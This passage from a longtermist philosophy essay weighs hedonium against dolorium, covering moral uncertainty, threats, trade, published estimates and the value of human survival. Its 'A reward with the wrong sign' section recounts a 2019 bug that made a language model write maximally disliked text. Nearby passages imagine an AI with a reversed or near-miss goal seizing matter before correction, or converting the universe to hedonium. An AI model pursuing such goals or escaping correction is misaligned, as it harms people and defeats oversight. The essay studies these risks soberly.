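The argument is convincing about the counter, but less so about pleasure in general. Some pleasures are about something, such as being pleased that a friend has recovered. Others, like warmth or euphoria, don't seem to be about anything, and it isn't clear that they need a world to refer to. On Heathwood's theory, a pleasant sensation is one the mind wants to be having, so hedonium would only have to refer to its own sensation. Even if Armstrong is right, animals also have memories and expectations, so hedonium might need minds only as complex as a mouse's. That would lower H without making hedonium impossible.

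His argument would also lower D. Repeating "I am in agony" doesn't make a program suffer, so dolorium would need whatever richness real pain requires.

### Whether the same objections apply to dolorium

The objections based on what hedonium leaves out don't apply as easily to dolorium. If Nozick's machine offered a lifetime of torture, few people would find it less terrible because the torturer was simulated. Hardly anyone thinks that replaying one moment of agony forever is acceptable because it lacks variety, or that pain matters less to someone who has no friends. Even someone who thinks the trillionth copy of a blissful experience adds almost nothing may find it hard to say the same about the trillionth copy of an agonizing one.

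This suggests that one ingredient is enough to make a future bad, although a good future needs many, so moral theories should agree more about dolorium than about hedonium. Hedonists think dolorium is terrible because of how it feels. Preference theorists would agree if the minds desperately want the pain to stop, and objective-list theorists can include pain on their list of bad things. The model that multiplies factors to calculate value also needs a separate account of suffering. Its scores run from 0 to 1, so it can't score any future below zero, but a universe of agony is surely worse than an empty one.

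However, pain alone could make a future terrible without making it the *worst* possible. A pluralist who thinks that the best lives contain love and achievement may think that the worst contain betrayal, humiliation and ruined projects. The worst future would then have to be full of people who had trusted others and spent years on their projects. On this view, dolorium is too simple to be the worst future, just as hedonium is too simple to be the best.

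We can't easily tell which answer is right, partly because philosophers have spent less time on what makes lives bad. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* notes that we have only a limited understanding of the sources of ill-being, especially those other than pain. Even if the pluralist is right about the worst *life*, dolorium could be the worst use of energy. Suppose a mind in simple agony takes 1 joule and counts for 10 units of badness, while a mind that is also betrayed takes 20 joules and counts for 50. The betrayed mind is worse off, but it yields only 2.5 units per joule. A complex hell would be worse overall only if the betrayal increased badness by a larger proportion than it increased energy use.

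The difference between these answers matters to someone unsure which moral theory is right. Suppose they give hedonism a 40 percent chance of being true and pluralism 60 percent, and score each theory's best future at +1, its worst at −1 and an empty universe at 0. The scores for pluralism below are invented.

| | Hedonium | Dolorium |
|---|---|---|
| If hedonism is true | +1 | −1 |
| If pluralism is true and pain alone makes the worst future | 0 | −1 |
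| If pluralism is true and the worst future is complex | 0 | −0.2 |

If pain alone makes the worst future, hedonium has an expected value of 0.4 and dolorium has one of −1. This person would then need hedonium to be 2.5 times as likely as dolorium before accepting a risk of both. If the worst future is complex, dolorium's expected value is −0.52, and hedonium would need to be only 1.3 times as likely.

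The exact ratios depend on how the person compares scores across theories, and there is no agreed method for doing this. But as long as dolorium is bad and hedonium is roughly worthless under pluralism, the ratio stays above one. So someone who thinks that pleasure and pain matter equally can still treat dolorium as more important than hedonium, just because they might be wrong about what is good.

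Someone who accepts the second answer, and so expects the worst future to be complex, has to worry about both dolorium and cruel societies that never optimise anything for pain. But hedonium and dolorium would cancel out in the pluralist's view only if dolorium were about as close to neutral as hedonium is, and it's hard to find anything in pluralism that would support that.

### One galaxy out of twenty billion

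If some people want a universe of hedonium and others want almost anything else, they could divide the universe. Bostrom suggests a very uneven division in a passage from *Superintelligence* that *Superintelligence odds and ends II* quotes. He supposes that an AI has been told to do whatever is morally right and that hedonistic utilitarianism is true. He proposes letting the AI convert everything into hedonium except a small preserve, such as the Milky Way, where humans and other animals could flourish for billions of years and perhaps develop into something greater. He says he would be inclined to prefer this even though it would be morally wrong if hedonistic utilitarianism were true. He thinks someone could make this choice and still give morality great weight.

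As a fraction, the concession is tiny. Moorhouse and MacAskill count 20 billion galaxies that a civilisation starting from Earth could affect, so one galaxy is

1 ÷ 20,000,000,000 = 0.000000005 percent

of the total. That is about the same as one second in 634 years. Bostrom's passage mentions a hundred billion galaxies, which would make the share five times smaller.

The happiness lost by not turning the Milky Way into hedonium is enormous in absolute terms. By Bostrom's older estimate that one star could support the equivalent of 10²⁵ human brains, a galaxy with a hundred billion stars could support 10³⁶. Häggström therefore objects to Bostrom measuring the loss as a fraction of the universe. The other galaxies become hedonium either way, so the choice affects only the Milky Way. It might be a choice between 10²⁴ beings who thrive and 10⁴⁵ who are even happier. He argues that if hedonistic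 utilitarianism is true, choosing the smaller number would be a far greater wrong than any other that people have committed on Earth. He compares Bostrom's reasoning to excusing a murder because more than seven billion other people are still alive. He admits that he would like to keep the Milky Way too, but he doubts that this is consistent with giving morality great weight.

Häggström's objection works against a hedonist who adds up pleasure without limit. Someone who is unsure whether hedonism is true has a better reason to keep the preserve, because the preserve is worth a great deal if hedonium turns out to be worthless, and keeping it gives up one part in 20 billion of the possible value if hedonism is right.

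Whether the division is generous to everyone else depends on how much they value additional resources. A person who mainly wants humanity to survive and flourish might get nearly everything they want from one galaxy. But under Bostrom's proposal, a pluralist who thinks that twice as many rich lives are twice as good would lose almost all the value they think is possible. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that, on a view like that, even an ideal society spread across the Milky Way achieves only one 20-billionth of what was possible.

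## How either extreme could come to be made, and how likely it is

Neither hedonium nor dolorium is likely to arise by accident. Each is a particular arrangement of matter, and a civilisation would have to devote enormous amounts of energy to machines that do nothing but feel. So the chance of either depends mostly on who ends up controlling the resources of space and what they want.

### Who would want hedonium

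The obvious candidates to make hedonium are hedonistic utilitarians, or an AI acting on their theory. Few people accept that theory today, so it would first need to become much more popular.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay in the same series as *No Easy Eutopia*, argues that widespread moral convergence is unlikely, even if people have time to think and AI advisers that are better at philosophy than any human. That weakens the hope that people will become hedonists if hedonism is right. Today's agreement about goods such as health and wealth will matter less once people can design minds. Even two committed classical utilitarians would have to agree on which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently. If no fact settles those questions, one utilitarian's hedonium could be nearly worthless to the other.

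Hedonists have one reason to be more hopeful. Feeling a great pleasure may incline any being to believe that the pleasure is good, in which case very different beings would all end up wanting more of it. This resembles the claim about direct awareness that Carlsmith rejects, but it assumes less, because people can be inclined to believe something whether or not the belief is justified. Forethought sees some merit in the idea but warns against being confident in it.

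Wealth might also help. Future people may be millions or billions of times richer than we are, and someone who has everything they want for themselves could spend the rest on doing good, even if they care about it only slightly. But billionaires today don't behave much like this. They own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5 percent return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 percent of that income.

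People could also build hedonium out of themselves, or out of copies of themselves. They would have to want ever more pleasure without ever having enough, and be willing to give up nearly everything else. Someone could coherently want 2,000 blissful copies of themselves twice as much as 1,000. But many people say they would refuse Nozick's experience machine, and becoming hedonium would mean giving up more. The most efficient mind might have no memory or language, in which case it's doubtful that the person who had it built would be the one enjoying it. A purely selfish person has no reason to create pleasure for somebody else, so selfishness would probably lead to very happy people but stop well short of hedonium.

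The third possibility is a trade, in which a small group of hedonists gets a share of space that other people don't much want. Forethought compares this to a multi-millionaire who wants every Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait. He owns a tiny fraction of the world's wealth, but he can still end up with most of the coins because most of their owners would rather have the money. Hedonists don't care where their hedonium is, so they could give up any claim to the Milky Way in return for distant galaxies that few other people have any use for.

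How much space committed hedonists would get depends on how many others also want as much as possible. Forethought's rough guess is that if 1 in *N* people is altruistic, altruists will make up about 10 in *N* of those who always want more. If 1 person in 10,000 is a committed hedonist and the same guess applies to them, they would make up 1 in 1,000 of the people competing for distant galaxies. An equal split would then give them 20 million of the 20 billion galaxies that a civilisation from Earth could affect.

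Several things could prevent the trade. If a few people hold all the power, there may be no hedonists among them. A majority could ban hedonium because they find it repulsive, even if they would lose nothing by allowing it. Trade also does little for groups that all want the same galaxies. They might agree on a mixture, such as minds that are both blissful and wise, but this would probably yield less pleasure per joule than hedonium.

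### Who would want dolorium

A threat could lead to suffering on a huge scale without anyone wanting suffering for its own sake. One side might want resources or concessions from another that cares what happens to other minds, and threaten to make some of those minds suffer. If the other side refuses, the first might carry out the threat, perhaps so that others will believe its later threats.

Jacy Anthis (2022), in *The Future Might Not Be So Great*, points out that threats may rarely need to be carried out to work. Potential victims might also prevent them by committing in advance never to give in, or by establishing norms against interfering with one another. However, Anthis counts long prison sentences as a present-day example of a threat, and societies carry those out all the time. Forethought isn't sure that a legal system that reliably blocked such threats would be stable or acceptable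 to everyone. Little public research exists on the subject, partly because learning about threats can make them more likely, so anyone estimating their probability has very little evidence to use.

Even a few threats could matter a great deal to someone who gives extra weight to suffering. If H equals D and that person's exchange rate is 100, dolorium made with 1 percent of a civilisation's energy would slightly more than cancel out hedonium made with the other 99 percent.

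Cruel or vengeful people would want suffering more directly. But a sadist presumably wants a victim who can beg or be humiliated, someone who wants revenge wants a particular enemy to suffer, and someone who believes sinners deserve eternal torment wants them to know what they did. If the most efficient dolorium has no memory or sense of self, there is nobody in it to punish. So these motives are more likely to produce elaborate hells than dolorium, with less pain per joule. A pluralist who thinks the worst futures are full of humiliation and betrayal may consider such hells no better.

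The main obstacles to cruelty on this scale are that few people are that cruel and that everyone else has reason to stop them. Both obstacles are weaker if one person has all the power. In an August 2022 interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, the philosopher William MacAskill imagined ancient Rome developing advanced AI. He said he would worry about a future controlled by Nero or Caligula even if the AI did exactly what they told it.

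An AI could also make dolorium even if nobody wanted suffering, because its designers accidentally reversed its goal. They might have been trying to prevent suffering.

### Why good aims are more common than bad ones

Chapter 9 of MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) compares eutopia, the best possible future, with anti-eutopia, the worst. MacAskill thinks anti-eutopia would be worse than eutopia would be good. He still thinks the future is good in expectation, because he considers eutopia much more likely.

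This argument relies on what motivates people. They often do good things because those things are good, whether for themselves, their families or strangers. When they do something bad, it's usually a means to something else or a side effect. Someone who has a painful operation wants to get well, and a factory farmer wants cheap meat, with the hens' misery as a side effect. As technology improves, people should find it easier to get what they want without the side effects.

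In the 80,000 Hours interview, MacAskill asked how many people in history had been "effective anti-altruists", who set out to cause as much suffering as possible. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, added that such people would find it hard to work together, because they would have to agree not to be sadistic to each other.

This is a good reason to think that dolorium is less likely than hedonium, but it isn't clear how much less likely. Anthis lists reasons why a spacefaring civilisation might harm others deliberately:

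- recreation, such as safaris and war games
- labour, such as building colonies in distant parts of the galaxy
- scientific experiments
- threats
- revenge, justice and religion
- sadism

Better technology could remove some of these causes of suffering. A civilisation that needs workers or extras for its war games can probably build machines that feel nothing. But in revenge and some kinds of justice, the suffering is part of what people want. MacAskill's Roman example includes crowds who loved watching people die in the Colosseum. So people can want suffering as part of something they consider good, and this is more common than wanting as much suffering as possible.

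Most of these wants have limits. A crowd that wants to fill a stadium with victims has no obvious reason to fill a galaxy with them, and most people who want revenge are eventually satisfied. A hedonistic utilitarian, however, always wants more hedonium. This difference supports MacAskill's conclusion even if cruelty is fairly common, because people whose wants have no limit will want most of the distant galaxies. Exceptions include people who believe in infinite punishment and people who make threats, since they may choose the size of a threat to match how much the victim cares.

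### The futures in between

Comparing only the best and worst futures leaves out nearly everything that could happen. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) similarly criticises debates that consider only extinction or utopia, since survival could also lead to space colonisation that produces vast suffering.

MacAskill knows that most futures are neither. He told 80,000 Hours that there are an enormous number of ways to lose almost all of humanity's potential, and that these futures have a value close to zero, perhaps a little good or a little bad. But a small harm that is very likely can count for as much as a large benefit that is unlikely. Here is an example with invented numbers:

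| Future | Chance | Value | Chance × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eutopia | 1% | +100 | +1.00 |
| Anti-eutopia | 0.01% | −1,000 | −0.10 |
| Everything else | 98.99% | −1 | −0.99 |

Eutopia and anti-eutopia alone add up to +0.9, but the full total is −0.09.

Outcomes between the two extremes could be bad. If settlers take wildlife to other planets, they take predation and starvation too. A civilisation might also run huge numbers of simple digital workers, and Anthis notes that people have shown very little concern for small, strange minds without political power. He considers factory farming and the suffering of wild animals to be the two largest sources of disvalue today. Neither fits neatly into the argument from motives. People don't intend either, which suggests that their intentions are better than the results, but Anthis says that they arguably could end both and choose not to.

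MacAskill gives a reason to expect the middle to be better than this. He imagines future people who want great monuments in their honour and create workers to build them. Altruists could pay these people to make the workers happy, which should be cheap for an advanced civilisation. Because the people who want monuments don't care whether the workers are happy or suffer, both sides could get perhaps 99 percent of what they want. This only works if the altruists have something to offer and the other side is willing to deal with them.

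For a hedonist, the importance of the middle depends on how much more pleasure hedonium yields than ordinary life. In the table, eutopia is a hundred times as good as a typical future is bad. If it were a million times as good, a 1 percent chance of it would contribute +10,000, and the middle would hardly matter. A slightly bad middle would then cancel out eutopia only if the chance of eutopia were about one in a million. So this criticism is most convincing to people who doubt that hedonium is the best possible future or think almost nobody will build it.

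### A reward with the wrong sign

In 2019, a bug caused a small and fairly harmless version of the reversed-goal problem. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler and colleagues trained a language model, among other tasks, to continue passages of text in a positive tone. People judged samples of its writing, and the researchers used their judgments to train a reward model, which predicted how much people would like a given continuation. They then trained the language model to write text that would score well. To stop it from drifting into strange strings of words that happened to score well, they subtracted a penalty for text that was too unlike natural language:

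score = predicted rating − penalty for unnatural text

While reorganising their code, the researchers introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. This would usually have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty, and the combined effect was to keep pushing the model towards natural language. In effect, it was now maximising

score = −(predicted rating) − penalty for unnatural text

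The researchers had told people to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text. The model quickly learned to write nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers described the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output". They were asleep during training and noticed only once it had finished. They suggested a version of Toyota's Andon cord that would let any of the people rating the text stop the training.

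This case shows how a system that has learned what people want to avoid can use that knowledge to produce it. A more accurate reward model would make a reversed goal worse, since it would be better at identifying what people hate. The penalty, which was meant to keep the text readable, also made the result worse because it kept the unwanted text readable too.

This case is still a long way from dolorium. The model produced offensive writing, not pain, and even the lowest-rated short passage is far from the worst thing that could happen. Anyone who read the output could see the problem, and the researchers could throw the model away. To make dolorium, an AI would need a reversed goal that concerned feelings, the error would have to survive testing, and the AI would have to be powerful enough to take over large amounts of matter before anyone could correct it. The case shows that real software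 can contain this kind of bug, but we can't infer from it how likely the bug would be in a system that people had much more reason to check.

The result of a reversal would also depend on the original goal:

| What the designers intended | The goal with its sign reversed | What the AI would make |
|---|---|---|
| As much pleasure minus pain as possible | As much pain minus pleasure as possible | Dolorium |
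| As little pain as possible | As much pain as possible | Dolorium |
| As much pleasure as possible, ignoring pain | As little pleasure as possible | No pleasure, and no particular amount of pain |
| As many paperclips as possible | As few paperclips as possible | No paperclips |

Reversing an AI's goal leads to dolorium only if the designers included pain in that goal. An AI built solely to prevent suffering would therefore be among the most dangerous if its goal were reversed.

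### When nearly right is worse than completely wrong

A reversed sign is an extreme example of what people who study s-risks call a near miss, where designers get an AI's goal almost right and the result is worse than if they had given it a completely unrelated goal. An AI built only to make paperclips has no direct reason to create minds, but one built to fill the galaxy with happy minds will create a huge number of them. If its idea of happiness is slightly wrong, those minds might turn out to be severely depressed, for example. This would produce far less suffering than dolorium made with the same energy, because suffering isn't the AI's goal, but it could still be much worse than a galaxy of paperclips.

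There is hardly any risk of a near miss if nobody tries to give an AI human values, and none if the attempt succeeds completely. The risk peaks somewhere in between, but nobody knows where, so more research could raise or lower it.

However, unrelated goals aren't necessarily safe. MacAskill says it matters whether an AI that takes over makes happy paperclips or unhappy ones. An AI that cares nothing about minds might still create them if they were useful, and it would have no reason to spare them pain. An AI with nearly the right values might avoid the worst kinds of torture. So it isn't clear that near misses cause more suffering overall than unrelated goals do, though an AI with the sign of its values reversed might be bad enough to outweigh everything else.

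Whether to accept the risk depends on what someone values. Suppose that a future with no hedonium or dolorium contains one millionth of the suffering that dolorium would. Suppose also that giving an AI a concern for pleasure and pain creates a 10 percent chance of hedonium and a 1 in 10,000 chance that a reversed sign leads to dolorium. For someone who only wants to prevent suffering, this makes the future about a hundred times worse, because expected suffering rises by that factor. For someone who weighs pleasure and pain equally, the expected gain is about a thousand times the expected loss. The risk stops being worth taking at an exchange rate of around 1,000, where one unit of pain counts as much as 1,000 units of pleasure.

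### Competition, and why the two may rise together

A comment under *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* argues that there may be very little hedonium or dolorium. In its scenario, many cultures and technologies spread through space with little coordination. Those that use their resources to reproduce expand faster than those that use them to create bliss or torture minds, so selection works against both substances.

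Small differences in growth compound over time. Suppose two civilisations start with equal resources. One doubles its resources every century, while the other spends a tenth of its resources on hedonium at the start of each century and doubles the rest. After fifty centuries, the second has about half a percent as much as the first.

But hedonists can expand as fast as anyone else and build their hedonium once there is no more space to claim, when most stars will still have a long time left to burn. Forethought notes that people who care about the far future as much as the present are likely to save more, and so may come to control more of the world's wealth. Selection would then favour patient hedonists. They would still need to defend what they own, and their successors would need to want hedonium after thousands of years of behaving like everybody else. A powerful government could also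 end the competition by dividing up space in advance.

According to the comment, hedonium and dolorium tend to be likely in the same futures. If powerful groups want hedonium, their rivals can threaten them with dolorium. If nobody powerful cares about pleasure or pain, that threat is pointless, and nobody builds hedonium either.

This link affects what happens if hedonism becomes more popular, but it doesn't change the value of the future if we already know the expected amounts of energy. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that hedonists become powerful. If they do, 20 percent of all energy goes to hedonium and 5 percent goes to dolorium through threats that somebody carries out. Otherwise, nobody makes either.

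| Chance that hedonists become powerful | Expected energy for hedonium | Expected energy for dolorium |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 4% | 1% |

Doubling the hedonists' chances doubles both amounts. If H equals D, this is better for someone with an exchange rate below 4 and worse for anyone with a higher one.

The next commenter asked whether threats of extreme torture would be more common than promises of extreme pleasure. A group that wants something from hedonists could offer to build hedonium in return. It would have to build the hedonium if the hedonists accepted, whereas someone making a threat has to carry it out only if the victim refuses. If most negotiations succeed, promises would produce more hedonium than threats produce dolorium, assuming that people make both equally often and on the same scale.

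### Published estimates

All the published numbers are judgements rather than measurements, and most are about the value of the future as a whole, which includes far more than hedonium and dolorium.

An exception is *A Complete Quantitative Model for Cause Selection* (Dickens, 2016), which presents a spreadsheet for deciding where to donate. Dickens entered a probability of 0.05 for hedonium and 0.01 for dolorium. For most inputs, users are meant to enter a range that they are 80 percent confident contains the true value. The spreadsheet combines the resulting estimate of how much good a charity does with a starting assumption that extremely effective charities are rare, so uncertain estimates count for less. This helps with uncertainty about charities, but it doesn't make the guesses about the far future more accurate.

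Shulman objected in the comments that people would be less than a fifth as likely to aim for the worst outcome as for the best, and asked what Dickens thought a poll would show. Dickens agreed that one fifth was probably too high and changed the ratio to one fiftieth. He thought ordinary humans were extremely unlikely to choose dolorium, but that the chance of a malevolent AI was too large to ignore.

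The effect of this change depends on the exchange rate. Dickens valued hedonium at 1,000 for each human brain's worth of energy, on a scale where a wealthy human counts as 1. If dolorium is equally intense and the chance of hedonium stays at 5 percent, the two together contribute:

| Exchange rate | With a 1% chance of dolorium | With a 0.1% chance of dolorium |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +40 | +49 |
| 10 | −50 | +40 |
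| 100 | −950 | −50 |

The change makes little difference to someone who weighs pleasure and pain equally, but it turns a bad future into a good one for someone who weighs pain 10 times as heavily as pleasure. Dickens made the change after reading a single comment, which suggests how uncertain the original number was.

The guesses about hedonium also affected his advice to donors. In his model, animal advocacy came out about twice as good as AI safety research. When he assumed that hedonium wasn't a good outcome, AI safety research came out about twice as good as The Humane League, an animal charity.

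Shulman also questioned whether teaching people to care about tiny minds would make dolorium less likely. People who don't care about tiny minds have no reason to make them miserable, but anyone who wanted to make the world as bad as possible could do it far more efficiently if they cared about such minds. As with near misses, a better understanding of what matters is dangerous when it is used toward the wrong goal.

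Anthis instead listed the main arguments about whether human expansion into space would be good or bad, and scored each on how strongly it pointed in either direction. Where two arguments relied on the same evidence, he divided the evidence between them to avoid counting it twice. He then combined the scores in several ways, for example on linear and logarithmic scales, and also considered other people's estimates. The total was highly negative about 30 percent of the time, weakly negative 40 percent, weakly positive 30 percent, and almost never highly positive.

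These percentages describe how often different ways of combining subjective scores gave each result, so they don't mean that there is a 30 percent chance of a terrible future. The results may also depend on how someone divides up the arguments, since listing one worry under two headings can give it extra weight if the adjustment for overlap is wrong. Anthis advises taking all such estimates with "golf balls of salt". He concludes that the expected value of human expansion isn't highly positive, which is a more cautious claim than saying it's negative.

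Sotala and Gloor argue in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017) that s-risks are comparable to extinction risks in severity and probability. But most s-risks would involve no dolorium, so someone could agree with them and still think the chance of dolorium is tiny.

The most recent figures come from MacAskill. In *What We Owe the Future*, he put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1 percent of what it could be. According to Forethought, he raised this to nearly 10 percent after hearing some of the arguments about convergence and trade, then lowered it to between 5 and 10 percent after studying them more closely. Moorhouse and MacAskill use "survives" to mean avoiding extinction and any other catastrophe this century that would leave the future with almost no value.

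A figure of 10 percent is an average over all the futures in which humanity survives in this sense, and it doesn't determine how likely the extremes are. It could mean a 10 percent chance of the best future and a 90 percent chance of something worth almost nothing, or a 30 percent chance of the best future and a 20 percent chance of one as bad as the best is good. Someone with an exchange rate of 2 would welcome the first prospect and reject the second.

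## How the worst case changes the value of human survival

Estimates like MacAskill's 5 to 10 percent use a scale on which human extinction scores 0 and the best future humanity could realistically reach scores 1. Moorhouse and MacAskill place any other future on this scale by asking which gamble between these two outcomes would be as good. For example, a future scores 0.3 if it is as good as a 30 percent chance of the best future and a 70 percent chance of extinction.

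This works for every future between the two fixed points, extinction and the best future. It fails for a universe of dolorium, which is worse than certain extinction, the worst possible gamble between them. Anyone who thinks of the future as a percentage can easily miss this and assume that zero is the lowest possible score. Survival would then seem, at worst, no better than extinction.

To score a future that is worse than extinction, we need a different gamble. Suppose someone can choose between certain extinction and a gamble with a probability *q* of a terrible future W and otherwise the best future. If they think the two options are equally good, then

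*q* × (value of W) + (1 − *q*) × 1 = 0

and so

value of W = −(1 − *q*) ÷ *q*

If the largest risk of W they would accept is 50 percent, W scores −1. If it is 1 percent, W scores −99, and if it is one in a million, about −1,000,000.

Someone with a lexical view might refuse the gamble however small *q* is. MacAskill (2025) excludes such views in *Better Futures*, the series that includes the essay with Moorhouse, by considering only theories that satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility theory. One of these axioms, continuity, requires that some risk of W be small enough to accept.

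### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Assume that H equals D and that a universe made entirely of hedonium is worth 1. If humanity survives, we expect 1 percent of all resources to go to hedonium and 0.01 percent to go to dolorium. For someone with an exchange rate of *k*, the expected value of survival is

0.01 − 0.0001*k*

This is +0.009 if *k* is 10, zero if *k* is 100, and −0.09 if *k* is 1,000. Someone who ignores dolorium gets +0.01 in all three cases, which is nearly right when *k* is 10 but has the wrong sign when *k* is 1,000.

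Suppose humanity has an 80 percent chance of surviving this century, and consider three projects. The first removes all risk of extinction, the second halves the expected amount of dolorium, and the third raises the expected amount of hedonium by half, from 1 to 1.5 percent of resources. The table shows how much good each would do, in thousandths of the value of a universe of hedonium.

| Exchange rate | Ending the risk of extinction | Halving the dolorium | Raising the hedonium by half |
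|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.0 | +0.04 | +4 |
| 10 | +1.8 | +0.4 | +4 |
| 100 | 0 | +4 | +4 |
| 1,000 | −18 | +40 | +4 |

At an exchange rate of 100, the good and the bad are equally large, so the same percentage change in either makes the same difference. Halving the dolorium, for example, is worth as much as raising the hedonium by half.

Preventing extinction, unlike the other two projects, multiplies whatever comes afterwards. A person who doesn't know whether their exchange rate is above or below 100 can't tell whether preventing extinction does good or harm, but can be sure that less dolorium is better. Halving the dolorium is therefore the safer choice, but at an exchange rate of 10, ending the risk of extinction does more than four times as much good. The table also leaves out cost. People know some ways to make a deadly pandemic less likely, but nobody has shown how to halve the expected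 amount of dolorium.

MacAskill estimates that, once we allow for uncertainty about morality, suffering should get roughly 4 to 10 times as much weight as happiness. With those weights, the value of survival in the example is between 0.009 and 0.0096, so the possibility of dolorium barely lowers it. He also expects people to create bad things less often than they miss chances to create good ones, and he thinks it is hard to find ways to reduce s-risks. He therefore suspects that making good futures better is generally a higher priority than reducing s-risks, although he is "far from certain".

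### Whether survival is good on balance

Hopeful philosophers often write about what humanity could achieve. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, points out that this doesn't show what humanity is likely to achieve. Parfit believed that our descendants might make the future very good, which is a much weaker claim than that they will. A pessimist can agree about humanity's potential and still predict that people will waste it. Todd May, who is more pessimistic still, argues that we should take seriously the idea that human extinction would be desirable, because people torment so many animals and will probably continue to.

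Fanciullo reports in *Why prevent human extinction?* that several theorists see the existence of humanity as valuable in its own right. On this view, survival could be worth something even if all future pleasure and pain cancelled out. But this value would have to be astronomically large to make up for much dolorium.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018) give the fullest defence of preventing extinction in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*. They add up welfare across all beings, count a new happy life as good and a new miserable one as bad, and conclude that nearly all of the expected value or disvalue comes from futures in which humanity settles space.

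Brauner and Grosse-Holz begin by imagining that today's world spreads to other planets. Human lives are probably good on average, farmed animals' lives are probably bad, and wild animals' lives are very hard to judge but may well be bad. In their mathematical model, total welfare is positive if each animal counts in proportion to its number of neurons, and negative if it counts in proportion to the square root of that number. A human has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse, by textbook figures, so a mouse's welfare counts for about 1/1,200 as much as a human's under the first rule and about 1/35 under the second. They have little confidence in the model's other assumptions either, and say that changing them could flip the sign again.

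This makes extrapolation a poor basis for either conclusion. Both conclusions rely more on an argument about motives, such as MacAskill's argument that future people are very unlikely to value exactly what we consider bad.

That argument is much less persuasive to someone who gives suffering extra weight. People can create suffering while pursuing goals we would approve of, and a future that is mostly happy could still contain far more agony than an empty universe. In a reply to the essay, Pilz, Bergman and colleagues also explain why reducing the risk of extinction could do more harm than good in expectation.

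Brauner and Grosse-Holz have a better argument for people who put suffering first, which is that the universe might not stay empty without us. Suppose that human settlement of space would be bad, with a value of −1. If humans die out, there is a probability *p* that someone else settles space instead, with results *x* times as bad. The expected value of extinction is then −*px*, so human survival is the lesser evil if

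*x* > 1 ÷ *p*

If *p* is 50 percent, the others would have to do more than twice as much harm as we would.

In a supplement to *Better Futures*, MacAskill and Trammell say that another species on Earth would more likely than not develop a civilisation eventually, and that there is perhaps about a 50 percent chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe if nobody from Earth did. If the two are independent and any such civilisation would spread through space, *p* is at least 75 percent, and the others would need to be only a third worse than us. But latecomers would reach less of the universe because it is expanding, so it would be harder for them to do more harm in total than we would. It's also unclear why they would be worse than us. Ours is the only civilisation we know of that might settle space, and it already makes animals suffer in factory farms.

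Humans might also reduce suffering that already exists elsewhere, such as among animals on other planets. In a rough estimate, Brauner and Grosse-Holz assume that future people will spend 40 times as many resources on goals that we would endorse after careful reflection as on goals directly opposed to them. With a ratio of 10 to 1, the same calculation implies that humans would create more suffering than they relieve. There is little evidence for either ratio.

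Finally, efforts to prevent extinction often have other benefits. Measures against pandemics and nuclear war would also prevent disasters that humanity would survive but that might make society crueller, and they often require countries to cooperate. These benefits give people who worry about suffering a good reason to support such efforts, but a weaker reason to prioritize them, since someone who mainly wants more cooperation could promote it directly.

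Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that reducing the risk of extinction ranges from neutral on some moral views to extremely good on others. Their case seems strong for people who weigh happiness and suffering about equally. For people who give suffering much more weight, it depends heavily on what others would do with the universe, and predicting that is close to guesswork. Even someone who decides that human survival has negative expected value has strong reasons not to try to cause extinction, including the harm to everyone alive and the considerable chance of being wrong.

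### Quality before expansion

Jacy Anthis thinks it is circular to argue that we should keep humanity alive now and let wiser descendants decide whether to settle space. The argument assumes that our descendants will choose well, when the worry is that they won't. They also may not be able to change their minds, because self-copying probes are hard to call back once they have been sent to other stars. Brauner and Grosse-Holz also expect little benefit from waiting, because most of the bad futures they imagine are controlled by indifferent or malicious agents, who would make worse decisions than we would.

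Anthis divides the value of the long-run future into how many individuals exist at each moment and how good each one's existence is. Population risks threaten the number of individuals, and extinction is the most extreme of these. A future full of dolorium is a quality risk, meaning one that threatens how good their existence is. He recommends that humanity make sure its future would be worth living in before spreading through the universe.

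The number of future lives wouldn't matter if something fixed their average quality at zero, just as their quality wouldn't matter if there were no lives. Anthis makes this point in reply to the objection, sometimes raised, that survival has to come first. Both problems can become impossible to fix, e.g. if an advanced AI permanently adopts its designers' values, so the order in which we multiply number and quality doesn't tell us which to work on first.

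He thinks people should put preventing extinction first only if the future is *highly* positive, because they have other good options. For instance, in the example above, survival is still worth slightly more than extinction at an exchange rate of 90, but eliminating all extinction risk would add only 0.2 thousandths, while halving the dolorium would add 3.6 thousandths.

### Surviving and Flourishing

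MacAskill and Trammell put the choice between these two kinds of work into a simple model:

expected value of the future ≈ S × F

Surviving (S) is the probability that humanity avoids a catastrophe this century that would leave the future with almost no value. Flourishing (F) is how good the future will be on average if humanity does avoid one, on a scale where 1 is the best future it could realistically reach.

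MacAskill illustrates the model with S at 80 percent and F at 10 percent. Removing all the risk of catastrophe would add 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. Raising F to 100 percent would add 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, which is 36 times as much. Even raising F from 10 to 12.5 percent would do as much good as removing all the risk. Flourishing is probably harder to improve, so he claims that it and survival are "in the same ballpark" as priorities, not that Flourishing is 36 times as important to work on.

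The model includes s-risks in F, which MacAskill and Trammell assume is currently positive. If F were −0.1 instead, removing all the risk of catastrophe would change the total by 0.2 × −0.1 = −0.02, which would make things worse. The argument for improving F would remain, and would even be slightly stronger, because F would have more room to improve.

Even a positive F may not be enough, because efforts to prevent catastrophes mostly make a difference in worlds where catastrophes are likely. In the supplement's example, we are equally likely to be in either of two worlds:

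| | Risk of catastrophe | Flourishing |
|---|---|---|
| Well-run world | 2% | 19% |
| Badly run world | 38% | 1% |

Flourishing averages 10 percent across the two. But if somebody prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, there is a 95 percent chance that they are in the badly run world. The future they save is then worth, on average,

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19% = 1.9%

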